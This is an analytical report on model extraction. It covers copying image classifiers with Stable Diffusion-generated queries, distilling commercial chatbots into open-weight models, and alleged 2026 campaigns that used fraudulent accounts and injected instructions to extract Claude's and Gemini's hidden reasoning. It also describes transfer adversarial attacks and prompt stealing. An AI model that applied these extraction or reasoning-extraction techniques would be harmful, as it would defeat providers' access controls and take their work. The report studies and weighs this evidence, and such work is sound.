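The function f turns an image into a list of features and comes from the public network. Only W and b are the owner's work. For ViT-L/16 and ten classes, they contain about 10,000 numbers, compared with some 300 million parameters in the whole network. An attacker who downloads the same network already has f and, if the service returned exact probabilities, could in principle solve for W and b with about a thousand queries, as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regressions. An attacker with a different but equally good network cannot solve for them this way, but that network's features probably separate the classes in a similar way. Agreement was still 91.1% when the victim used a smaller vision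 transformer, ViT-B/16.

However, the victims built on vision transformers were also much more accurate, which by itself tends to raise agreement. Raj and Varma's results for owners who retrained the whole network allow a fairer comparison. These are the figures for CIFAR-10:

| Victim's network | Layers the owner trained | Victim's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Last only | 82.0% | 77.9% |
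| ViT-B/16 | Last only | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-34 | All | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | All | 98.3% | 91.1% |

Once the ResNet victim was about as accurate as the transformer, it was no harder to copy than the transformer. Raj and Varma write that the fully retrained transformers were again easier to copy than the ResNets, but this is clear only for the indoor scenes.

None of these datasets is specialised. If features learned from everyday photographs distinguish tumours poorly, the owner of a tissue classifier will probably have to retrain the whole network. The extra vulnerability may then largely disappear. The benefit to the attacker looks more robust. A surrogate built on CLIP reached 77.1% agreement with the ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.5% for one built on ResNet-34.

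### Generators trained on specialised images

An attacker might get further by replacing Stable Diffusion with one of the several generators now built for specialised fields. *DiffusionSat* (2023) describes a satellite-image generator that accepts a location, a date and the ground distance each pixel covers. Setting that distance could help with EuroSAT, where an ordinary description of a residential area failed, perhaps because the images had the wrong scale. *PixCell* (2025) presents a generator for microscope slides of tissue, the kind of image in PCAM.

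Generators of chest X-rays are harder to get. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) offers the weights of its model, ChexGen, to researchers who have credentials for the MIMIC-CXR data. *Dataset and Benchmark for Enhancing Critical Retained Foreign Object Detection* (2025) used another generator, RoentGen, which required a signed user agreement with Stanford. Neither model is open-weight in the sense used here, because the public can't freely download it.

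Attackers can also adapt a general generator themselves. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) compares three ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on satellite and aerial images. But an attacker with enough images to do this could send them directly to the victim model, as Raj and colleagues did with ultrasound frames. An attacker could likewise send the public satellite images used to train DiffusionSat instead of generating new ones. A specialised generator helps most when its weights are public but its training images are not, or when the attacker needs more variety than the public images offer.

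No one appears to have published a test of model extraction with any of these generators. The PCAM experiment would be easy to repeat with a tissue generator. A generator that imitated real tissue images perfectly would improve on Stealix by about 14 points at the same budget.

Recent work on industrial images relies on hosted generators. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a system that sends Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a photograph of a defect-free part and a description of a defect, and gets back a picture of the part with that defect. *FLASH* (2026) describes a similar system based on an OpenAI image model, in which an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, proposes a plausible defect from an image of the part. Both teams wanted training data for defect detectors, but an attacker could use the same method to copy a detector. The attacker would need a photograph of a defect-free part, which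 is usually much easier to find than an example of "defect type 7", but might need many queries to discover which of the generated defects the victim's model puts in that class.

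## What do downloadable weights add to a hosted image service?

An attacker can download Stable Diffusion or buy images from a company that keeps its generator's weights private. Published tests of model extraction compare attacks that use Stable Diffusion with attacks that train a generator from scratch or send public photographs to the target model. They don't compare Stable Diffusion with a hosted service, so they measure how much a good generator helps, but not how much of that help depends on having the weights.

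Shi and colleagues describe their attack as using hosted generators. The attacker enters harmless prompts into online Stable Diffusion APIs. They name as alternatives DALL-E 3 and Imagen, whose weights OpenAI and Google have not published. They report no results with either, but nothing in the method requires the weights.

### What each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Could a hosted image service supply it? |
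|---|---|---|
| Class-name prompting (Shi and colleagues; Hondru and Ionescu) | Finished images from harmless prompts | Yes |
| Stealix | Finished images, plus gradients through a vision-language encoder | The images, but not the gradients |
| DA-Fusion | Gradients through the generator, to learn a soft prompt | Only as a form of fine-tuning |
| DiMEx | Control of the generator's latent input | Not through an ordinary prompt |
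| Adapting a generator to a new field | Weights that the attacker can train | Only if it offers fine-tuning |

Stealix needs gradients only through OpenCLIP, so the encoder has to be open, but the image generator does not. Stable Diffusion 2 probably follows Stealix's gibberish prompts only because it encodes text with OpenCLIP, so the prompts may not work on a hosted generator that encodes text differently or rewrites prompts before using them. They may also fail on newer open generators. *GenSyn10* (2026), a benchmark of generated images, notes that Qwen-Image-2512 interprets prompts with a full vision-language model instead of CLIP.

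DiMEx chooses its own latent codes, but hosted services usually accept only a prompt and perhaps a seed, a single number that fixes the random noise. A customer can use a seed to repeat an image but not to generate the slight variations DiMEx needs for its clouds of similar images. Control over latent codes would be a clear advantage of open weights if DiMEx's published results were more reliable.

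Adapting a generator requires the most access. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) fine-tunes three versions of Stable Diffusion with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, then uses them to generate training images for classifiers. However, the fine-tuning used an entire real dataset, and an attacker with that dataset could have sent its images straight to the victim model.

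### Data and skill

For everyday subjects, images bought from a hosted service should meet the attacker's need for data about as well as images from a downloaded generator. Open weights matter more in specialised fields, where there may be no hosted service to buy from. They also let the attacker lower the guidance strength, which controls how closely images follow the prompt. A hosted service may not let customers change this setting.

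Open weights may reduce the skill needed to write good prompts, but they don't reduce the skill needed to make images, since typing a prompt into a website is easier than installing a generator. A hosted chatbot that accepts pictures could do what InstructBLIP did on EuroSAT, so Stealix's lead of about 11 points over InstructBLIP there is a rough estimate of what the open encoder added. This estimate is probably too high because the comparison favoured Stealix in other ways.

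### Computing time

Zhuang and colleagues timed each attack on the EuroSAT classifier, using one V100, a data-centre GPU with 32 GB of memory.

| Attack | Images generated | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 0 | 0.5 |
| Real Guidance | 5,000 | 3.3 |
| DFME | 20 million queries | 4.5 |
| DA-Fusion | 5,000 | 5.4 |
| Stealix | 5,000 | 6.3 |
| Hondru and Ionescu | 50,000 | 28.6 |

Knockoff Nets generates no images, so its half hour is roughly the time needed to query the victim and train the surrogate. Subtracting that half hour from Real Guidance's total leaves 2.8 hours to generate 5,000 images, or two seconds each. The same subtraction for Hondru and Ionescu's attack also gives two seconds per image, which suggests that nearly all of its 28.6 hours was spent generating ten times as many images.

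Stealix also takes time to optimise its prompts. On EuroSAT, each prompt takes about 18 seconds, and the attack needs about 500 (50 for each of ten classes), for a total of 2.5 hours. The PEZ method's original setting of 5,000 steps would have taken about three minutes per prompt, or 25 hours in total.

DFME's 4.5-hour figure is misleading because the victim model ran on the same machine, which allowed more than 1,200 queries per second. At ten queries per second over the internet, 20 million queries would take 23 days. That rate would add only a few minutes to the attacks that send 5,000 images.

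A hosted service generates images on its own hardware, so an attacker who downloads the weights instead needs more computing power of their own. This is a small obstacle with Stable Diffusion 2, since one GPU can finish the whole attack in an afternoon. Newer open generators are much larger. According to *GenSyn10*, Qwen-Image-2512 has 20 billion parameters plus 7 billion in its text component, and HunyuanImage-3.0 has 80 billion. At two bytes per parameter, these would take up 54 GB and 160 GB of memory, too much for a V100 unless the attacker compresses them. HunyuanImage-3.0 uses only 13 billion parameters at a time, but this mainly saves computation, because all 80 billion still have to be stored.

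### What 5,000 images cost

The cost of the images is:

own generator = hours of GPU time × rental price per hour

hosted service = number of images × price per image

Suppose a V100 rents for $1 per hour and a hosted service charges either 1 cent or 4 cents per image. Real prices vary between providers and change often. The last row of the table also assumes that doubling the denoising steps from 25 to 50 doubles the time per image.

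| Images | GPU time | Rented GPU | Hosted at 1 cent | Hosted at 4 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (Stealix) | 2.8 hours | $2.80 | $50 | $200 |
| 50,000 (Hondru and Ionescu) | 28 hours | $28 | $500 | $2,000 |
| 200,000 (Shi and colleagues) | 224 hours | $224 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

At these prices, the attacker's own generator is 9 to 71 times cheaper than a hosted service. The service would have to charge about 0.06 cents per image to match it on 5,000 images. But open weights hardly change whether a company can afford an attack of this size. Even $200 is a small sum for a company that wants to copy a competitor's product, and it would probably spend more on the salary of whoever ran the attack.

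Downloadable weights matter more when an attacker needs 200,000 images. Buying the images from a hosted service for $8,000 would cost more than three times what Shafran and colleagues estimated for labelling all of CIFAR-10 by hand, while generating them on a rented GPU would cost about a tenth of that estimate. Shi and colleagues call their attack economically feasible because it needs only 5,000 queries to the victim, but they don't include the price of the generated images. Most of the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training on those images, so buying far fewer would probably make the copy much less accurate.

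The cheap Stable Diffusion APIs that an attacker might use exist partly because the weights are public. Any company with suitable hardware can sell images from an open generator, if the licence allows it, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of GPU time. It would therefore be fairer to compare open generators with services such as DALL-E 3, whose owner faces no competition from other hosts of the same model.

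### Logs and content filters

A hosted service can record the customer's account, prompts and images, while running a downloaded generator leaves no record with anyone else. Those records could help investigators trace a copied model, but they would be hard to interpret. Twenty thousand requests for "a photo of a dog" are unusual, but they could come from someone making training data for an ordinary classifier. The image service has no record of the attacker sending the pictures to the victim model, unless the same company runs both. If someone used Imagen to copy Google's image-analysis service, for example, Google would have records of both the image requests and the queries to the copied service.

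Image services have their own reason to look for bulk purchases. *RAPID* (2026) proposes a real-time defence against attackers who collect prompts and images from a service to train a rival generator. A detector for this might also catch someone collecting images to copy a classifier, although that person's prompts would probably be more repetitive. No one has published a test of this. The victim model's owner still sees every query wherever the attacker gets the images, so open weights don't hide the extraction itself.

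Hosted services' content filters are irrelevant to most of the published attacks because the prompts are harmless. They would matter to someone copying a content filter, who needs the kind of pictures those services try to block. In the attack on an image-safety classifier, Real Guidance produced no unsafe images, much as if a service had blocked them all, and its copy was no better than guessing. Stealix's copy was 23 points more accurate.

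This is the best evidence that open weights enable an attack that a hosted service would prevent, but it is one small experiment. Real Guidance also used a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion, so the absence of a hosted service's filter was not enough by itself. The test images came from a public dataset of safe and unsafe pictures, which an attacker could send to the victim without generating anything.

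### Do newer generators make better copies?

Published attacks on image classifiers mostly use Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2, which are old for image generators. Zhuang and colleagues expect that more powerful open generators could improve Stealix considerably, but did not test any. Searches found no extraction test that used FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Qwen-Image.

The closest evidence points the other way. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025 as sources of training data. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using the class names as prompts, trained a classifier on the images alone, and tested it on real photographs. They also trained object detectors on some of the same images, after another model, SAM3, had marked where the objects were. These are some of the results:

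| Source of training images | Year | Classifier's accuracy | Detector's score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | – |
| FLUX-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 6.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 3.1 |

The newer generators make better-looking pictures and follow prompts more closely, but classifiers trained on those pictures are much worse. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports the same pattern in a smaller comparison, where a classifier trained on 130,000 generated images reached 59.2% accuracy with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 55.9% with version 2.1 and 52.8% with the larger SDXL.

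Lack of variety seems to be a major cause. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of real images that have at least one generated image close to them, based on features extracted by a CLIP model. They also measured *density*, which rises when many generated images are close to real ones. Many of the poorly performing generators had high density and low coverage, meaning they kept producing similar, typical pictures and missed much of what real photographs show.

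Fine texture was another problem. Classifiers that could see only 9-by-9-pixel patches did especially badly when trained on generated images, while those that saw only the shapes in a scene lost less accuracy. Decoding from the latent space explains little of the overall decline. When the researchers passed real photographs through the encoders and decoders of three generators and trained classifiers on the results, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to about 70%, and FLUX's encoder and decoder did no worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

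None of these tests queried a victim model, so they don't directly measure extraction. The victim's answers could correct the labels of images that show the wrong thing, but that doesn't seem to be the main fault, because classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated images fairly well. A victim would therefore return the expected label for most of them, and the attacker would learn little beyond what the prompt had already supplied. Soft labels might reveal more, but they can't add the missing kinds of picture.

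The texture problem may matter less for victim models such as CIFAR-10 classifiers, because shrinking images to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of their fine detail, but the images would still lack variety.

An attacker might get more from a new generator by writing better prompts. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced the class names with detailed captions, the newer generators recovered part of their lost accuracy. GPT-4.1-nano, a hosted language model, wrote the captions from real training images, which a data-free attacker wouldn't have. Such an attacker could ask a language model to invent varied scenes, but the researchers did not test this. They also used the same low guidance scale of 2 for the generators, and some of the newer ones might do better with a different setting.

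Fine-tuning can change the ranking too. In the LoRA experiments in *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset*, Stable Diffusion 2.0 gave better training images than version 1.5 on all three datasets, although SDXL still did not come first. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably the better choice for an attacker who relies on class names. Anyone who downloaded it in 2022 can keep using it, regardless of which newer generators developers release.

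## Are open-weight language models used to copy commercial ones?

Researchers have openly fine-tuned open-weight language models on the answers of commercial ones since at least 2023. Since February 2026, American developers have also accused Chinese laboratories of training on such answers secretly and on a far larger scale. But those laboratories build their own models, so they probably did not need anyone else's weights.

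An attacker copying an image classifier may have no suitable images, such as photographs of retinas or faulty parts. Copying a language model requires questions instead, which are easy to write or find in public collections. A suitable surrogate is harder to find, because a network must already know a great deal of language before it can learn much from the essays or computer programs that the target model writes.

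### From prompts to a copy

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide an attack into writing queries, collecting answers and training the surrogate. Against a commercial chatbot, this usually means:

1. The attacker writes prompts that cover the wanted skills, or has a language model write them.
2. The attacker sends each prompt to the commercial model, stores the answer, and throws out refusals and obvious errors.
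3. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model on the prompt-answer pairs, which means continuing its training on this much smaller collection.

For a prompt x and an answer of T tokens, y_1 to y_T, the usual loss in step 3 is:

loss(θ) = − Σ log p( y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}; θ ), for t = 1 to T

Here p is the probability that the surrogate, with parameters θ, assigns to the victim's next token given the prompt and the victim's answer so far. For example, if the victim's answer is "The capital is Canberra", the loss falls as the surrogate assigns a higher probability to "Canberra" after "The capital is".

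This loss is the cross-entropy used in image classification, applied once per token. Each token works much like a hard label, so a single query with a 500-token answer supplies 500 labels, although many are easy to guess from the words before them. Training on this loss teaches the surrogate to predict the victim's wording, whether or not the answer is true. The surrogate can therefore lower the loss substantially by learning the victim's tone and layout.

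### Two jobs for an open model

An open-weight model can generate the queries, as Stable Diffusion does in the attacks on image classifiers. But an attacker can easily do without one by using public question sets or real users' conversations, or by prompting the victim model to generate more questions.

The open model is more valuable as the starting point for the copy. Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker may fine-tune an existing model or train one from scratch. Training from scratch begins with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The network gets most of its grammar, facts and programming ability from this stage, which also accounts for most of the cost. An attacker who downloads a pre-trained model gets these abilities for free and pays only for the commercial model's answers and the fine-tuning.

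Copying a language model can be easier when the attacker starts from the same open model it was built on. Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, copied services built on BERT, an open language model from Google, by fine-tuning BERT on the services' answers. Random sequences of words worked as queries for several tasks, and the copies were only somewhat worse than the originals. The attacker did not need sensible queries because both models already had most of their knowledge of English in common, much as Raj and Varma's image classifiers shared features.

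### Early imitation models

The best-known early example is Alpaca, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University made in March 2023. They started with 175 tasks written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 similar tasks with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, on these examples. This took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100. Meta had offered the LLaMA weights only to approved researchers, but the weights had leaked onto the internet.

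Three hours on eight GPUs is 24 GPU-hours. According to Meta, pre-training LLaMA 7B took about 82,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, roughly 3,400 times as many. The victim model also generated the queries in this case, so the open model was only the starting point.

In a blind comparison by the Stanford team, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) explained why such results were misleading. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the copies had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving that the training examples did not cover well, they closed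 little or none of the gap between the original open model and ChatGPT.

Starting from a better model helped more than adding imitation data. The researchers also found that copying one narrow ability, such as answering a particular type of factual question, worked much better than copying ChatGPT as a whole. A company that sells a specialised language model therefore has less reason to be reassured by these results than OpenAI had in 2023.

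### Reasoning models

These conclusions are now dated in one respect, because newer commercial models write out a long series of intermediate steps, known as a *reasoning trace*, before answering. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, from which a surrogate can learn almost nothing about how to solve other problems. A trace shows how the model broke up the problem, checked its work and recovered from mistakes, and the token-level loss trains the surrogate on every step.

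In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few reasoning traces are enough. They collected reasoning traces and answers to 1,000 difficult questions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. Qwen solved 8 of the 30 questions in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards. Making the fine-tuned model reason past the point where it would have stopped raised this to 17, compared with 18 for Gemini.

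Gemini's 1,000 answers probably taught Qwen to work through problems at length, using mathematics it had already learned during its own training. The result does not show that they transferred most of Gemini's mathematical ability. When Qwen was trained on the full pool of 59,000 questions, from which the researchers had chosen the 1,000, it answered 16 of the 30 test questions correctly without the forcing. So many extra examples should have helped more if they were teaching Qwen mathematics it did not know. With only 30 questions, differences of one or two could also be chance.

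The same team later replaced Gemini's traces for the 1,000 questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and reported a better result. As with the prompt labels for CIFAR-10, an open model supplied data that the attacker would otherwise have taken from the victim.

DeepSeek itself had made similar models on a larger scale. For the release of R1 in January 2025, it fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from R1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size using reinforcement learning instead of R1's traces, so that it made many attempts and learned from those that succeeded, but this model scored only 47.0%.

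DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so there was no victim. But the result shows why attackers would want a model's reasoning traces, and why commercial services often hide or summarize them.

### The allegations of February 2026

In February 2026, three American developers described attempts to distil their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, describes one campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. They told Gemini to write its reasoning in the same language as the user's question. Google infers from the range of questions that they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected Gemini's reasoning. Google blames companies and researchers around the world for such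 attempts, but names none.

OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on the same day. In the passages quoted by The News, OpenAI says that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees got around its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also says the employees wrote code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising such concerns privately soon after R1 appeared.

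Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the most detailed of the three statements. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek for less than 1%.

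Some of this traffic was not imitation in the sense of the loss above. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A laboratory can use such grades to decide which of its own model's attempts count as successes in reinforcement learning. Laboratories also had Claude invent tasks for this kind of training. DeepSeek allegedly gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write the reasoning that might have led to them, which would produce usable reasoning traces even if Claude's original reasoning stayed hidden.

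### Later and larger figures

In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic raised its estimate for Alibaba in a September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which named seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives Anthropic's main figures, and the later ones are taken from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

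| Laboratory | Period (2026) | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July | Over 3.4 million |
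| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports more than 3,500 accounts for the 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day. If those accounts made all the exchanges, each averaged about 43,000, compared with about 1,150 in the June allegation. Perhaps the 3,500 accounts were only those active at the peak.

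According to Infobae, the operators of the Alibaba campaign allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. Alibaba then allegedly used this written reasoning to fine-tune its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

Moonshot allegedly took its queries from its own customers instead. According to Anthropic, the company secretly forwarded their requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi models had written them. Anthropic counted about 300,000 such requests in ten days, spread over 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It accuses DeepSeek of doing something similar with requests from people who used DeepSeek's models through outside programming tools. If this is true, paying customers wrote the prompts, and the resulting collection would resemble real use more closely than any prompts an open model could invent.

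According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic added in October that one laboratory had tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also alleged that Zhipu had distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3.

OpenAI made a further accusation on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a campaign to extract hidden reasoning and found related activity across more than 15,000 users, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. OpenAI attributed only a core group of these users to people linked to Moonshot. The Information, a technology news site, later cited anonymous sources in reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models.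 None of the three companies had publicly confirmed that report when IBTimes UK covered it.

### What has anyone confirmed?

IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* (2026). No one outside the companies and governments involved has published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm or refute the allegations.

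The evidence is strongest for the claim that somebody connected with these laboratories sent the requests. Anthropic says it matched internet addresses and request metadata, in some cases to particular researchers, and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these details, but they are specific enough that Anthropic would be taking a risk by inventing them.

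The size of the campaigns is less certain. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so customers there often go through resellers. One reseller's network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so it is hard to tell how many exchanges came from a laboratory. A laboratory also may not have trained on every exchange correctly attributed to it. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal training infrastructure, and requests for that kind of work, such as fixing a bug, are not distillation.

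How much the accused companies gained from distillation is the least certain point. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI endorsed the accusations on 8 September, naming six companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence without knowing how the same models would have performed if trained without outputs from Claude or GPT. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

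A rough calculation suggests that distillation on the scale alleged against Alibaba could have improved a model a great deal but supplied only a tiny part of its training text. If each alleged exchange produced an answer of 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported using nearly 100 times as many, 14.8 trillion, to pre-train V3, the model underlying R1. But 151 million exchanges would provide far more examples than the 800,000 DeepSeek used to turn Qwen models into strong reasoners.

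The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's report, published two days later, mentions Fable in only one distillation case, and Infobae describes an attempt by Zhipu to distill Fable. Anthropic reported only selected cases, so both accounts could be right.

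Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that DeepSeek's V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is only indirect evidence of copying, because it could result either from distillation or from the many ChatGPT answers that people have posted online. In the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that their web data contained such answers, but said that they had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training.

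Mahmood also argues that copying is the natural explanation for why Chinese models trail American ones by a steady margin of about seven months. However, the average he cites goes back to 2023, while the agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024. A laboratory that read the same papers and had fewer chips might stay several months behind without copying. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation is accelerating Chinese AI.

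Repeated accusations can make the evidence look broader than it is. Mahmood cites the February statements by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Toner (2026) cites the same three in testimony to the Senate. All three companies compete with the accused, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. The accusations may still be true, but independent investigators would need to see the logs to confirm them.

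The dispute is partly about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins, a long-running argument that Lichtenberg (2026) describes. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but it objects to false accounts, access from forbidden regions and breaches of its terms of service.

### Did the accused need open weights?

The accused laboratories probably didn't need anyone else's weights as a starting point. Alibaba allegedly fine-tuned its own Qwen models, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu also pre-train their own. These laboratories could have run the same campaigns even if Meta and every other American company had kept their weights private.

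They didn't need open models to write their prompts either, especially if they could use customers' conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers may find direct attacks simple enough to stop, but that purchases of such conversations from third parties remain hard to catch.

One entry in the agencies' list does involve an open-weight model, as the teacher. The agencies say that Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download in 2025. Moonshot could have run the model on its own computers without a false account or a query to OpenAI, so it is odd to list it beside models whose owners forbid such use.

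The list also includes Google's image generator twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and under its popular name, Nano Banana, so one alleged target of distillation was an image generator. Unlike the attacks with Stable Diffusion, none of the campaigns described here involved sending generated images to a classifier.

Open weights matter most to attackers who can't afford pre-training. Google mentions researchers among those who tried to extract Gemini's abilities, and OpenAI's memo, as quoted by Mahmood, also includes "some university research lab[s]". Neither company is reported to have said what models these groups trained, but a university team would very likely start from a downloaded one, as the Alpaca and s1 teams did. Seven GPU-hours of fine-tuning can now make such a model much better at mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning still can't produce a complete copy of a leading commercial model,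 and no published experiment has come close.

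## Which other attacks do open generative models help?

Some attackers use open generative models for goals other than copying a model. They may want to trick a classifier, steal a prompt that somebody is selling, or find out which pictures a developer used for training.

### Adversarial examples that transfer

An attacker usually needs gradients to compute the alteration in an adversarial example, and the victim's server doesn't provide them. But an alteration that fools one classifier often fools another that does the same task, so the attacker can compute it on a surrogate and send the altered image to the victim. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

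Shi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with surrogates trained on Stable Diffusion images and the victim's answers. Their most successful method, BIM, repeats a step like the one in ADA-Steal:

x ← x + α × sign( gradient of L( S(x), y ) )

Here L is the surrogate S's loss on the correct label y, so each step makes the correct answer less likely. α is 2/255, and no pixel value may end up more than 8/255 (about 3% of the full range) from its original value. In a targeted attack, the attacker sets y to the wrong answer they want the victim to give and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

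The table shows how often the altered images fooled the victim model. Every attack had 150,000 queries. TEBA, an earlier method, was the best of the rival attacks.

| | Chosen wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| TEBA, hard labels | 29.8% | 55.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, hard labels | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| TEBA, soft labels | 31.8% | 56.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, soft labels | 88.7% | 98.7% |

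The paper's abstract reports only the 98.7%, which comes from the easiest of the four conditions. The paper presents its method as an attack on services that return hard labels, for which the corresponding figure is 70.8%. The abstract sentence that gives the 98.7% also reports that the method used a hundredth of its rivals' query budget, but that claim comes from the extraction experiments and doesn't apply to the adversarial ones.

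The soft-label figures may not be reliable. The paper gives six for each dataset, from three methods tested with and without a chosen wrong answer. All six for CIFAR-100 are exactly 1.00 point higher than those for CIFAR-10, and the same is true of the six figures for DFME. Separate experiments would almost never produce this pattern, so at least one set of numbers is probably wrong. The hard-label result is also odd. Forcing a particular wrong answer should be harder than causing any mistake, but while this requirement cuts TEBA's success rate by almost half, it hardly changes the rate for Shi and colleagues.

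It is also unclear how much the queries to the victim helped, since the success rate was already rising quickly before the first query. For a common task like CIFAR-10, an attacker could instead download a trained classifier and compute the alterations on that, without generating any images.

Attackers can also use a generator to alter an existing picture, rather than to make training pictures. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes DiffAttack, which converts a real photograph into a latent code by running the diffusion process backwards. The attacker then changes the code, rather than the pixels, in the direction that makes a classifier fail. This requires computing gradients through the diffusion model, which is possible only with its weights.

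### Testing guesses at a prompt

In prompt stealing, the attacker wants the prompt itself, whereas Stealix searches for prompts as a means of copying a classifier. On marketplaces such as PromptBase, sellers display pictures made with a prompt and reveal the text to anyone who pays, typically $3 to $9. Buyers want to change the subject and keep the style, so a stolen prompt has to be readable. Gibberish like Stealix's would be hard to adapt.

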